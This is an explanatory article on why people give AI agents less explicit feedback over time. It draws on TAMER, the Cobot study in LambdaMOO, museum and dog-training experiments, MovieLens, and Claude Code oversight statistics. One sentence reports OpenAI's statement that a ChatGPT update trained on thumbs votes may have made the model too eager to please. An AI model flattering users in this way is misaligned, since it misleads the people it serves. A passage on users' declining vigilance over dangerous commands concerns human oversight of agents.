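# Why people give an AI agent less feedback over time, and how agents can cope

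## What explicit feedback is and how an agent learns from it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking one action after another. Examples include a household robot that tidies a kitchen and a coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs commands at a developer's request. People who train or use agents often tell them how they are doing by pressing a button for "good" or "bad", giving a rating or typing a correction. Since about 2000, researchers have built agents that change their behaviour in response. This is useful because a person can often judge a piece of work without being able to write in code what doing it well means. But people tend to give a lot of feedback at first and rarely give any later, so an agent that depends on it has less and less to learn from.

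### Programmed rewards and human ones

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a and receives a reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the state is the picture on the screen, the actions are the character's moves, and the reward is the points the game awards. The agent learns by changing its policy, written π, which is the rule by which it picks an action in each state.

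A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The action value, Q(s,a), is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Jumping over a skull in Montezuma's Revenge may earn no points immediately but still have a high action value, because the character survives and can score later. The state value, V(s), is the total the agent can expect if the policy picks the first action too. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than what the agent would do in that state on average.

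In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function before training starts. The function then returns a number at every step, even over millions of steps, and always returns the same number for the same event. A zero means only that the move scored nothing. But some reward functions are hard to write. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, gave the example of driving, where the car should stay on the road, avoid obstacles and go fast all at once. They also noted that the right behaviour for an agent that serves people may depend on whom it serves.

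A person watching the agent can score it without a formula, but much less consistently than a formula would. People choose when to comment, and a step without a comment does not amount to a score of zero, since the person may be content, unsure or out of the room. Their standards also change. Knox and Stone expected trainers to demand more as the agent improved, so that the same move would earn less praise, though they acknowledged the following year that they had not tested this.

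In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed ratings from 50 people who each watched agents learn three games, for five or ten minutes a game. The same person often gave very different scores to similar stretches of behaviour, most visibly in the two longer and more exploratory games. Ji and Chen interpret this as a shift in what people expect. Their plots are consistent with that interpretation, but they don't show when each score was given, and random noise would look much the same. In either case, a program can't treat the scores as it would treat points in a game, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the central theoretical contribution of the work on human feedback.

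### Explicit or implicit, volunteered or requested

Explicit feedback is a signal that a person gives on purpose to judge or correct the agent. Implicit feedback is behaviour that could imply a judgement, though the person did not offer it as one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses a household robot as its running example. An owner who rates the morning's cleaning two out of five in an app gives explicit feedback. If she grimaces while the robot cleans, or wipes the table again afterwards, that feedback is implicit. With a coding agent, typing "you changed the wrong file" is explicit feedback, while rewriting the agent's function by hand without comment is implicit.

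Researchers draw the line between explicit and implicit feedback in different places. Metz and colleagues define explicit feedback as deliberate, yet they classify a spoken complaint as implicit, because a program has to interpret the words before it has a number to learn from. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies coding agents in real use, also classifies the corrections that users type after a job as implicit. Intention seems the better test for explaining why people stop commenting, because typing a complaint takes effort that a grimace does not, and a user can decide not to make that effort.

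It also matters who starts the exchange. The robot's owner may tell it, unasked, to vacuum before it mops, or the robot may ask her to rate what it has just done. Likewise, a developer may interrupt a coding agent to object to a library it has chosen, or the agent may stop and ask whether it may delete an old database. When an agent asks, its designers know how it picked the moments to ask about, but when people volunteer feedback, they pick the moments themselves, by an unwritten rule. Metz and colleagues point out that an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down therefore tends to mark a response that the user found very good or very bad. Such votes are a poor sample of the agent's ordinary work.

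Explicit feedback also varies in how much information it gives the agent. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey, separates evaluative feedback, which only assesses the result, from corrections and from guidance such as instructions and demonstrations. An evaluation can be as simple as a single number, and the agent still has to work out what it should have done instead. But it is easy to give, because a person may know that the agent did badly without being able to say why or do the task themselves.

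### Learning from key presses: TAMER

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", is a method for learning from such numbers alone. Knox and Stone first tried it on Tetris, then gave a more general version in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). Many later methods build on it or are defined by how they differ from it.

The trainer watches the agent play on a screen and presses "p" for positive feedback or "n" for negative. In Tetris, the trainer can judge where a piece landed while the next one falls. Knox and Stone told their trainers that pressing a key several times makes the judgement stronger, and that they could skip any move. The presses since the last step add up to one number, h.

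The agent then has to credit h to an action. This is easy in Tetris, because the agent places less than one piece a second. It is harder in Knox and Stone's other test, Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb one of them. There the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can react, so it spreads the credit for each press over several recent steps, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was responding to each. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds and, for this task, that every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds is equally likely. If a press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets a quarter, and the two before that get three-eighths each.

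With its labels in place, the agent fits a model, H(s,a), that predicts the number the trainer would give for action a in state s. (Papers usually put a hat on the H, to keep the estimate apart from whatever rule the trainer really follows.) The fitting is supervised learning, the same kind of procedure that teaches a program to label photographs: every judged action is an example and h is its label. For Tetris, Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes, meaning empty cells with a block somewhere above them. After each judgement the agent takes the error, h − H(s,a), and adjusts the weight w of every feature:

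new w = old w + α × error × f

f is the amount by which the action changed that feature, and α is a small step size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holes are the only feature, their weight starts at 0 and α is 0.01. The agent drops a piece that makes two new holes and the trainer presses "n" once, so h is −1. The model had predicted 0, so the error is −1 and the weight becomes 0.01 × (−1) × 2 = −0.02. The model now predicts −0.04 for any placement that makes two holes and 0 for one that makes none, so a single press has changed what the agent will do even in positions the trainer has never seen.

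When h is zero the agent skips the update, since the trainer may not be paying attention or may have stopped training altogether.

The agent computes H(s,a) for every available action and takes the one with the highest prediction. It never tries anything at random, so it could get stuck, but Knox and Stone found that it explored enough in their tasks. This is because a good trainer keeps punishing a bad action until its prediction drops below that of an alternative, which the agent then tries. This doesn't work if there is a better action that the trainer does not know about.

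A reinforcement learner whose only reward comes at the end of a game has to work out which of many earlier moves earned it. TAMER does not add up future rewards, because it assumes that the trainer already considered a move's consequences when she pressed the key. To turn a standard reinforcement learning program into TAMER, Knox and Stone therefore set the discount factor to 0 and replace the programmed reward with h. Zhang and colleagues describe the trainer's number as closer to an action value than to a reward, because it rates a move on the assumption that the agent will then behave as the trainer wants. On this reading, the rating should not depend on how well the agent currently plays, an assumption that the later method COACH drops.

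The model also lets the agent keep choosing actions by H(s,a) after the trainer leaves. Earlier agents had mostly used human feedback directly as ordinary reward in reinforcement learning, without building a separate model to predict it.

Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained agents to play Tetris. After each trainer had done two practice runs, the agents cleared about 66 lines a game on average by their third game. One of the self-taught learners in Knox and Stone's comparison needed 120 games to reach 50 lines a game. Human training made the agents learn faster but did not make them better players in the end, since the strongest self-taught programs went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines over thousands of games. In Mountain Car, nineteen people trained agents, whose lead over a self-taught learner was smaller. The five worst trainers' agents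 did somewhat worse than one version of that learner.

A weighted sum of hand-picked features does not work well when the state is raw video. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaces it with a neural network and credits each judgement to what the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. After 15 minutes of feedback on the Atari game Bowling, the agents often outscored their trainers. Several reinforcement learning methods of the time had scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270 after training on the order of days.

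### Who gives the feedback

The trainers in such experiments had a short job with a clear end, and sometimes a reason to do it well. Knox and Stone promised whoever trained the best Tetris player a choice of Russian vodka or a good dinner. (The same instructions told the students among them that they could stop giving feedback if the agent became so good that watching it was boring.)

Companies that build language models get much of their feedback from paid raters before a model's release. A rater usually sees two outputs, or two short clips of behaviour, and says which is better. The developer then trains a reward model to score the preferred one higher, and the reward model supplies rewards during training. This can require few human judgements. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which people judged as little as 1% of the agent's actions. These raters are paid to answer queries, and the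 company can replace any who tire of it.

Developers also collect feedback from people who use a finished system. OpenAI said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that an April update to ChatGPT had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this may have helped make the model too eager to please. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) collected satisfaction ratings on a coding-agent platform with 15,000 users and trained a model to predict satisfaction, so that its predictions could supplement the ratings.

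The loss of feedback matters most with users, because nobody pays them to keep giving it. They use the agent to get code written or a floor cleaned, and a rating is an extra favour to the developer. Wang and colleagues, citing Chen and colleagues, write that users of deployed systems rarely judge an interaction directly. When users do, it is usually at the end of the job, long after the agent first pleased or annoyed them.

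## Evidence that feedback declines

Some of the earliest evidence that people stop giving an agent feedback comes from LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users moved between rooms, chatted and acted out gestures by typing commands such as "hug". In September 1999, researchers at AT&T Labs connected a program called Cobot to the server as if it were another user. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people.

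### Five months of Cobot

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes an agent that at first only answered people who addressed it. On 10 May 2000 the researchers also let it speak unprompted and learn from the reactions, and they logged everything until 10 October. Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions, such as bringing up sports or politics, commenting on the mood of the room, introducing two users to each other, starting a "roll call" (a word game in which everyone who agrees with a phrase joins in) or staying quiet. Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and Cobot applied the feedback to its latest action. Gestures such as a hug or a spank also counted, but for less.

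Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and chose its actions by mixing the policies of the users present. Isbell and colleagues chose this design partly because they expected a few users to do far more training than the rest and did not want those few to decide how Cobot behaved towards everyone.

As expected, a few people gave much of the feedback. Cobot took 63,123 actions over the five months, and users gave feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. The actions include the times when Cobot chose to stay quiet, which probably drew little comment. Of the 254 people who gave any feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer and 15 did so 50 times or more. One person, whom the researchers call User M, gave feedback on 594 actions, nearly a fifth of the 3,171.

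Cobot's average reward fell, whereas a reinforcement learning experiment normally counts as a success if the average reward rises. Isbell and colleagues plotted both the net reward, which subtracts punishments from rewards, and the absolute reward, which adds up all feedback, good or bad. A fall in the net reward alone could have meant that users had come to dislike Cobot and punished it more. But the absolute reward fell too, which means that users were giving less feedback altogether.

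The curves are cumulative averages, so each value covers every action from the first day up to that point. Suppose users commented on 10 of the first 100 actions and none of the next 100. The cumulative average would fall only from 10% to 5%, even though feedback had stopped. The falling curves show that later feedback was sparser than earlier feedback, but not how sparse it became or when.

Two individual users provide better evidence than the users as a group, because Cobot had clearly learned what these two liked. It chose roll calls for User M with probability 0.99. For User S, who gave feedback on 69 actions, it chose comments on the mood of the room with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 if it had picked at random. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a longer account of the project, shows that Cobot's behaviour shifted towards each user's tastes whenever that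 user was in the room. Yet both users gave feedback less often over the months. The researchers' explanation is that once Cobot behaved as these users wanted, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake.

This evidence has a gap, because the researchers do not mention adjusting the curves for how often each user was present. If User M had visited the Living Room less in September than in May, her curve would also have fallen, even if she commented just as often while she was there.

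Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was a poor measure of success, and possibly the wrong one. If satisfied users stop commenting, an agent can score worse as it serves them better. They also believed that LambdaMOO users' tastes drifted, because these users valued novelty and could come to find a once-popular feature irritating. Interest in Cobot had surged before. When it first offered statistics on who talked to whom, the share of events in the room that users directed at it rose from 3 in 1,000 to over 50 in 1,000. Later features brought new bursts of interest, which eased off to a higher level than before.

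Instead of relying on average reward, the Cobot study compared what each user had rewarded with the policy Cobot learned for that user and with what Cobot did when that user was present. For User M, all three agreed almost perfectly.

Satisfaction can't fully explain the decline. For the vast majority of users, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to random, which the researchers attribute mainly to those users giving little feedback. Cobot had hardly adapted to these users, so they can't have stopped giving feedback because it had learned their preferences. Some of the overall decline must come from users who tried the commands and lost interest.

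### Fifteen minutes with Mario

Over five months, it is hard to tell users who have stopped commenting from users who have stopped visiting. Short sessions with one trainer at one screen mostly avoid this problem. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, ran several hundred such sessions at NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam. Visitors trained a TAMER agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. The agent had to run right as fast as it could while collecting points. It gained 100 points for finishing a level and 1 for each coin, and lost 10 for dying and 0.01 for each step.

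Visitors came in groups of up to four, usually family or friends, and sat in the same room facing away from one another's screens. Each trained their own agent by pressing keys for up to 15 minutes and could quit at any time. They had no practice round, so the record starts with their first attempts.

Li and colleagues randomly assigned the visitors to four conditions. Some saw a leaderboard with the scores of others in their group, some were told that their facial expressions would train the agent along with their key presses, some got both, and some got neither. Only the key presses actually trained the agents.

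In all, 561 people aged 6 to 72 took part. The researchers dropped 63, including children without a parent's consent, people who had never played Super Mario and people who misunderstood the instructions. That left 498, compared with nine in Knox and Stone's original Tetris experiment.

The researchers then counted how many steps in every 200 received feedback. In all four conditions the count rose early in training and then "decreased dramatically". They show the drop in a chart but don't state its size. The visitors gave a lot of feedback at first. A later part of the analysis used about 207,000 key presses, more than 400 per visitor, or roughly one every two seconds of a full session. By comparison, User M took five months to comment on 594 actions.

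The early rise may only reflect people working out what the keys did. The later fall is more interesting because the agents had not yet mastered the game. Their scores climbed quickly and then dropped. Li and colleagues observed that trainers first taught Mario to run to the right, which is easy and earns the most points, and later moved on to complicated behaviour such as picking up mushrooms. The new behaviour earned no points and required the agent to unlearn some of the running. So at least some trainers still had things to teach while feedback was declining overall.

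The way feedback was counted could exaggerate the fall. Trainers could press the space bar to switch training off and watch the agent play with what it had learned, and they couldn't give feedback while training was off. If the count includes those steps, some of the silence came from trainers choosing to test the agent. If the later averages count visitors who had already quit as silent, that would also lower the curve, even if everyone still playing gave as much feedback as before. But neither seems likely to produce a dramatic fall in all four conditions unless a large share of visitors stopped training early, which would itself be a way of giving less feedback.

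### Teachers who kept pressing

Li and colleagues say their result supports earlier TAMER studies, in which trainers gave a lot of feedback early and very little later. The written results of one study they cite, *How humans teach agents* by Knox, Glass and colleagues, are less clear on this point. Knox and colleagues set out to test whether people give less feedback because they know they are teaching. Their main hypothesis was that a teacher would settle for a reasonably good agent and then cut back sharply on feedback, which could hold the agent back by leaving it fewer examples to learn from.

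To test this, Knox and colleagues had undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin give feedback to a TAMER agent playing Tetris. They told 27 students, the teachers, that the agent was learning from them. They told another 30, the critics, that they were critiquing a recording of an agent, though it was learning from them too. The critics had no reason to feel satisfied with a pupil's progress, so if the hypothesis were right, they should have kept giving feedback after the teachers began to give less. Their agents might then have ended up better, and the researchers pointed out that designers would in that case have to fool people to get the best training out of them. Another view among the researchers was that the teachers would be more engaged and would give more feedback.

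Knox and colleagues divided the first 720 piece placements into nine blocks of 80 and compared how often each group gave feedback. They found no significant difference between the groups in the overall rate or in how it changed from block to block. The two groups' agents also cleared similar numbers of lines.

A result like this can mean either that the groups are alike or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. The researchers therefore calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the rate of feedback, the data were 4.67 times as likely under "no difference" as under "some difference". For the agents' performance, they were 4.28 times as likely. By a common convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is substantial evidence.

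The experiment is good evidence that knowing you are a teacher doesn't make you comment less. It is much weaker evidence about whether people comment less over time, because two groups can have the same rate in every block while both rates fall. Knox and colleagues plotted the rate for each block, but the tests they describe compare the two groups, not either group's feedback in the first block and the ninth.

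The researchers described the students' rate of feedback as quite high and suspected that their own instructions were the reason. The instructions told students to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. Since a piece in Tetris nearly always lands somewhere better or worse, a conscientious student would press a key almost every time. In their next experiment, the researchers asked students to press a key if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent. These students gave feedback less often than the teachers in the first experiment, even though the agent worked in the same way.

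This comparison is weaker than the one between teachers and critics, because it is between two separate experiments and the researchers did not randomly assign students to the two wordings. Still, it suggests that how much feedback people give in a laboratory depends partly on what the experimenter asks for. Even with the softer wording, one trainer in an example from Knox and colleagues gave feedback on 34 of the first 40 pieces. The users of LambdaMOO, whom nobody had asked to do a job, responded to about one action in twenty.

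### Coding agents in everyday use

The best recent figures on how supervision changes with experience come from coding agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) covers the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the time, by default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action before taking it, but they could choose full auto-approval to let it act without asking. In either case, they could interrupt it at any point.

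Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Anthropic also measured the share of turns that users interrupted, where a turn runs from when Claude Code starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

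Experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often, and the two kinds of oversight are partly substitutes. Suppose Claude Code is about to edit the wrong file. A user who approves every step can refuse the edit, so there is nothing to interrupt. A user who has switched approvals off finds out only when the work is under way, and has to step in. Anthropic describes this as a change of strategy, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent run and intervening when something goes wrong.

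A user who switches from approving every action to only interrupting also gives the agent far fewer responses, even though their interruption rate nearly doubles. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off about ten actions. Someone who approves every action would therefore make about 40 decisions per session, while someone who only interrupts, on 9% of turns, would step in about once every three sessions.

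Experts in a task also tend to say less per agent action. In the same data, a prompt from a user whom Claude rated an expert at the task led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not experience with the tool.

Approvals and interruptions are imperfect measures of explicit feedback. A user may approve an agent's request only to get on with the work. Interruptions are unprompted, but they may not be judgements either. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their likely reason. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

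Anthropic offers other explanations for the trends. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more input. Because manual approval was the default, some of the rise in auto-approval may only reflect people getting round to changing a setting. The company also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, since users can test the code afterwards. Users who can't check the result without redoing the work have less reason to let the agent run.

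Anthropic's figures for its own staff look more like a straightforward decline. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct. That would be good for them, but it would still leave the agent with fewer corrections to learn from. The decline doesn't contradict the rise in interruptions among customers, because the staff figures cover one company's employees over time and count interventions per session, while the customer figures compare users with different amounts of experience and count interruptions per turn.

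The February figures predate a change in how Claude Code approves actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on most plans would use an automatic check instead of asking the user to approve each action. New users on these plans no longer start by approving every step, so the gap in auto-approval between new and experienced users may shrink or disappear. Anyone who repeats the study will have to separate the effect of what users have learned from the effect of the new default.

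None of these studies covers the best-known kind of feedback on a chat assistant, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down below a reply. A study of these votes would need to measure the share of replies each person rates, both within a conversation and over months of use. The Claude Code figures are a poor substitute. A coding agent that goes wrong may damage a user's files, which is a strong reason to interrupt it, while someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ignore it or ask again.

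### Within a session, over months and through departures

Feedback can decline because people comment less as a session goes on, comment less over months of use, or stop using the agent. A single falling curve can combine all three, and each affects an agent differently. To separate them, a researcher has to follow the same people over time and count how often each person saw the agent act and could have commented.

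Feedback can decline within each session without declining from one session to the next. Suppose someone makes eight comments in the first half hour with a coding agent and two in the second, and does the same every working day for a year. Feedback drops steeply in every session, but the agent gets as many comments per session in December as in January. The museum study measured only the decline within a session, because nobody came back for a second one, so we can't tell from it whether the visitors' feedback would have returned to its initial level the next day.

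People may also become less attentive during a session even as they keep responding. In August 2026, Anthropic described a test in which 1,053 paid participants blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each participant saw just one dangerous command, so the test compared different people at different points and didn't track changes in any one person's attention. Counting responses would not have revealed this difference, because every participant answered every prompt.

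In a decline over months, the same person comments less in later sessions than in earlier ones. Users M and S are the clearest examples, though uncertainty about how often they visited weakens the evidence. This kind of decline is harder for an agent's designer to deal with than a trainer getting tired by the end of an afternoon, because waiting until the next day won't restore the feedback.

The total amount of feedback can fall because users leave, even if nobody's habits change. If 100 users each comment on 10% of actions and half of them leave, the total number of comments halves, but the average rate stays at 10%. The average can even rise if the users who leave are the ones who comment least. If 50 users comment on 2% of actions and the other 50 on 18%, the average is 10%, and it rises to 18% when the quieter half leaves.

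This could matter for the Claude Code figures, which compare newer users with those who have stayed. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have approved more and interrupted more from their first week. The rise from 5% to 9% could then reflect both who stayed and what they learned.

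## Why people give less feedback

People may stop commenting on an agent because they are pleased with it, because they are used to its good behaviour, or because a comment isn't worth the effort. They may also be bored or tired, think the agent ignores them, or have stopped using it. Several of these causes can apply at once, and the silence means something different in each case.

### Satisfaction

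If people comment to change what an agent does, they should stop once they no longer want to change it. Isbell and colleagues gave this explanation for the declining feedback from Users M and S in LambdaMOO. Such satisfaction should reduce praise as well as criticism.

However, the explanation relies on indirect evidence that the two users were content, namely how well Cobot had learned their preferences. Satisfaction also doesn't easily explain why the museum visitors in Amsterdam gave less feedback before their agents had mastered the game. The visitors may have been satisfied with a mediocre player, but inferring that from the drop in feedback would be circular. A researcher would have to ask them during training how good they thought the agent was and how good they wanted it to be.

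### Judging an agent against its usual behaviour

Parents may cheer when a two-year-old uses the toilet and say nothing when a ten-year-old does. Such feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that it depends on how an action compares with what the agent currently tends to do. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people give agents this kind of feedback.

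The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. They told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them an example of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

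After every step, participants set a slider that ran from punishments (scolding and a mild electric shock) to rewards (praise and treats). The researchers scored the responses from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at 0.

Each participant trained the dog for three runs, although the researchers had scripted all its moves. In the first two runs, one group saw bad behaviour, another alright behaviour and the third good behaviour. In the third run, every dog took the alright route, so the first step was the same for everyone, but it was an improvement for the first group, no change for the second and a decline for the third.

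The improving group, which had seen a bad dog, gave this step an average score of 9.8 (median 24). The group whose dog had held steady gave it −18.3 (median −23.5), and the group whose dog had got worse gave it −10.8 (median −18). The improving group differed significantly from each of the other two, but those two did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue can't easily explain the difference, because all the groups were on their third short run.

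The evidence that people rewarded the improving dog is weaker than the evidence that they treated it better than the others. Its average score was only just significantly above zero, and the median was so far above the average that some participants must have punished the step. Participants had also been told in advance how good their dog was, so they may have been responding partly to the label. The experiment shows that people change the sign and size of their feedback, but not that they stop giving it, since participants judged every step.

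MacGlashan and colleagues use the advantage, an action's value minus the agent's average in the same state, to connect their result to silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good action is worth 10 and a bad one 0. If the agent picks each half the time, its average is 5, so the good action has an advantage of 5 and the bad one −5. Once it picks the good action nine times in ten, the average is 9 and the advantages are 1 and −9. When it always picks the good action, that action's advantage is 0.

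A trainer who judged purely by advantage would therefore praise less and less as the agent learned. The researchers consider this a useful way to teach because it saves the trainer work, and they built the COACH algorithm around it. But such a trainer would also criticize a rare mistake more harshly than a common one, whereas Cobot's most dedicated users, according to the researchers, let occasional mistakes pass. Judging by advantage could explain why these users gave less praise over time, but not why they tolerated occasional mistakes.

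The advantage doesn't fully explain the dog experiment either. The group whose dog kept behaving the same way had come to expect the step to the left, so the step's advantage was about 0, yet they punished it. They may also have been judging the step against the shortest route, which they were supposed to teach.

### Praise as a message

A trainer who thinks of praise as an incentive has a reason to keep giving it, because the learner may stop working without it. If she thinks of it as a way to tell the learner that an action was right, she can stop once the learner has understood. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, tested which of these views people hold.

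Their participants trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. If a dog gets a treat for each step towards the house and only a mild scolding for going back, it can collect the most treats by walking in circles and never going in. A trainer who thought of treats as incentives would try to avoid creating such a loop, but in the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants created at least one.

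Three later experiments, each with 180 people, used learners that actually adapted to the feedback. Some were programs that tried to maximize their rewards and often stayed on the path collecting treats. The people training them did not cut the treats for intermediate steps any more than people training learners that interpreted treats as messages. People seem to treat punishment as a message too. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one.

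Ho and colleagues also studied how praise changes as a learner improves. They had 41 people train a dog that was scripted to improve over four simulated days and then behave perfectly for seven. Rewards were scored as 1 for treats, 0.5 for "Good dog!" and 0 for doing nothing. Rewards for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 a day, but still averaged about 0.43 on day 12.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on a shorter version of this experiment, suggests that some trainers were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards. It acknowledges that the idea of praise as a message doesn't predict this by itself. A correct step is still correct the tenth time, so a trainer who only labels steps as right or wrong would keep praising it. Explaining the decline requires the further assumption that trainers consider what the learner already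 knows. They were able to do so, since their daily ratings of the dog's ability in the shorter experiment had an average correlation of 0.93 with its true ability.

Effort probably didn't cause the decline in praise, because participants had to respond to each step before they could continue, even if the response was to do nothing. We can't rule out that boredom contributed, because no comparison group trained a dog that failed to improve. After seven perfect days, participants still gave more praise than we would expect if they compared each step only with what the dog usually did. As in the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, they seem to have also judged each step against the goal.

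### When a comment isn't worth the effort

Outside such experiments, people can save time by saying nothing. A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, is that a person comments on a mistake when

(belief that it helps) × (expected repeats) × (loss per repeat) > cost of commenting

Suppose a coding agent writes a date in the wrong format, which takes its user one minute to fix. She expects two more repeats if she says nothing, and she thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a comment will prevent them. Commenting would therefore save her an expected 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 minute. Typing the comment takes 0.2 minutes, so she types it. Later the agent makes this mistake so rarely that she expects only 0.2 repeats. A comment would now save an expected 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1 minutes, less than the time it takes to type, so she fixes the date and says nothing.

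She would also stay silent if she still expected two repeats but put the chance that a comment would help at 0.05, because the expected saving would again be 0.1 minutes. An agent that sees only her silence can't tell whether it has nearly solved the problem or whether she has given up on correcting a mistake it makes as often as ever.

If the model is right, users will probably also stop praising an agent before they stop criticizing it. Praise saves time only if the agent might otherwise drop a good habit, so a user who thinks the habit is secure gains nothing by praising it. But the model leaves out people who comment because they are annoyed or enjoy commenting.

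The most similar model that has been tested includes enjoyment. *An Economic Model of User Rating in an Online Recommender System* (Harper, Li and colleagues, 2005) studied MovieLens, a website that recommends films based on its users' ratings. In its model, users gain from better recommendations and from the fun of rating, but rating takes time. Each further rating improves the recommendations by less than the one before. Once the recommendations are as good as they can get, a user keeps rating only while the fun is worth the time.

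Before that point, the model gives the best number of ratings as

x* = (βγ / (c − f))^(1/(1−β))

where γ is how much the user values better recommendations, c is the cost of a rating and f is the fun of giving it. β, between 0 and 1, is higher for people with unusual tastes. The formula assumes that other people's ratings no longer improve the user's recommendations and that c is greater than f. With invented values of β = 0.5, γ = 10 and c − f = 0.5, the user should rate 100 films. If c − f doubles to 1, the number falls to 25, so a small extra burden can put an end to a lot of feedback.

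Harper and colleagues surveyed 357 users and compared their answers with the number of films each had rated. As the model predicts, people rated fewer films if rating was estimated to take them more effort, and more films if they seemed to enjoy it. How much users valued better recommendations had no statistically significant effect.

The full analysis explained 34% of the variation in the number of ratings (on a logarithmic scale), but this is only modest support for the cost-benefit part of the model, because the other data, such as how often people logged in, still explained 30% without the scores for cost, benefit, fun and altruism. The fun score was also partly based on how often people rated films, so it was bound to be linked to the number of ratings to some extent. The analysis found no clear effect from better recommendations, but this may be due to poor measurement, since many users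 refused to put a price on a free service.

The survey also covers only a single point in time and only people who had already rated at least 30 films. It can help explain why some people rate more than others, but not why the same person rates less over time.

### Boredom and changed tastes

A person can lose interest in something the agent does even if the agent does it as well as before. For example, User O in LambdaMOO seemed to dislike Cobot's roll calls, especially after several in a row or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. A user like this might reward the first roll call and punish the fifth, even though both are the same action.

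Cobot's users gave both less praise and less criticism over time. Changed tastes alone can't explain this, because they would turn praise into criticism, at least for a while, without reducing the total amount of feedback. The users must also have cared less about commenting or had less reason to. People may get bored with commenting itself. Typing "punish" at a chat program is a novelty at first, but the enjoyment that Harper and colleagues included in their model could wear off.

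### Comments that seem to have no effect

Isbell and colleagues expected users to lose interest quickly unless they could see that their training changed Cobot's behaviour. Partly for this reason, they kept the learning problem small so that Cobot could learn from little feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal) provides some evidence that people give more feedback when they see it helping. In the study, 18 people taught Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative messages with a mouse. The number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to decline as people got used to the task. In interviews, participants said they had given more feedback once they realized it was helping. Several said Sophie learned in stages, with large improvements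 all at once, which is roughly how its algorithm behaved.

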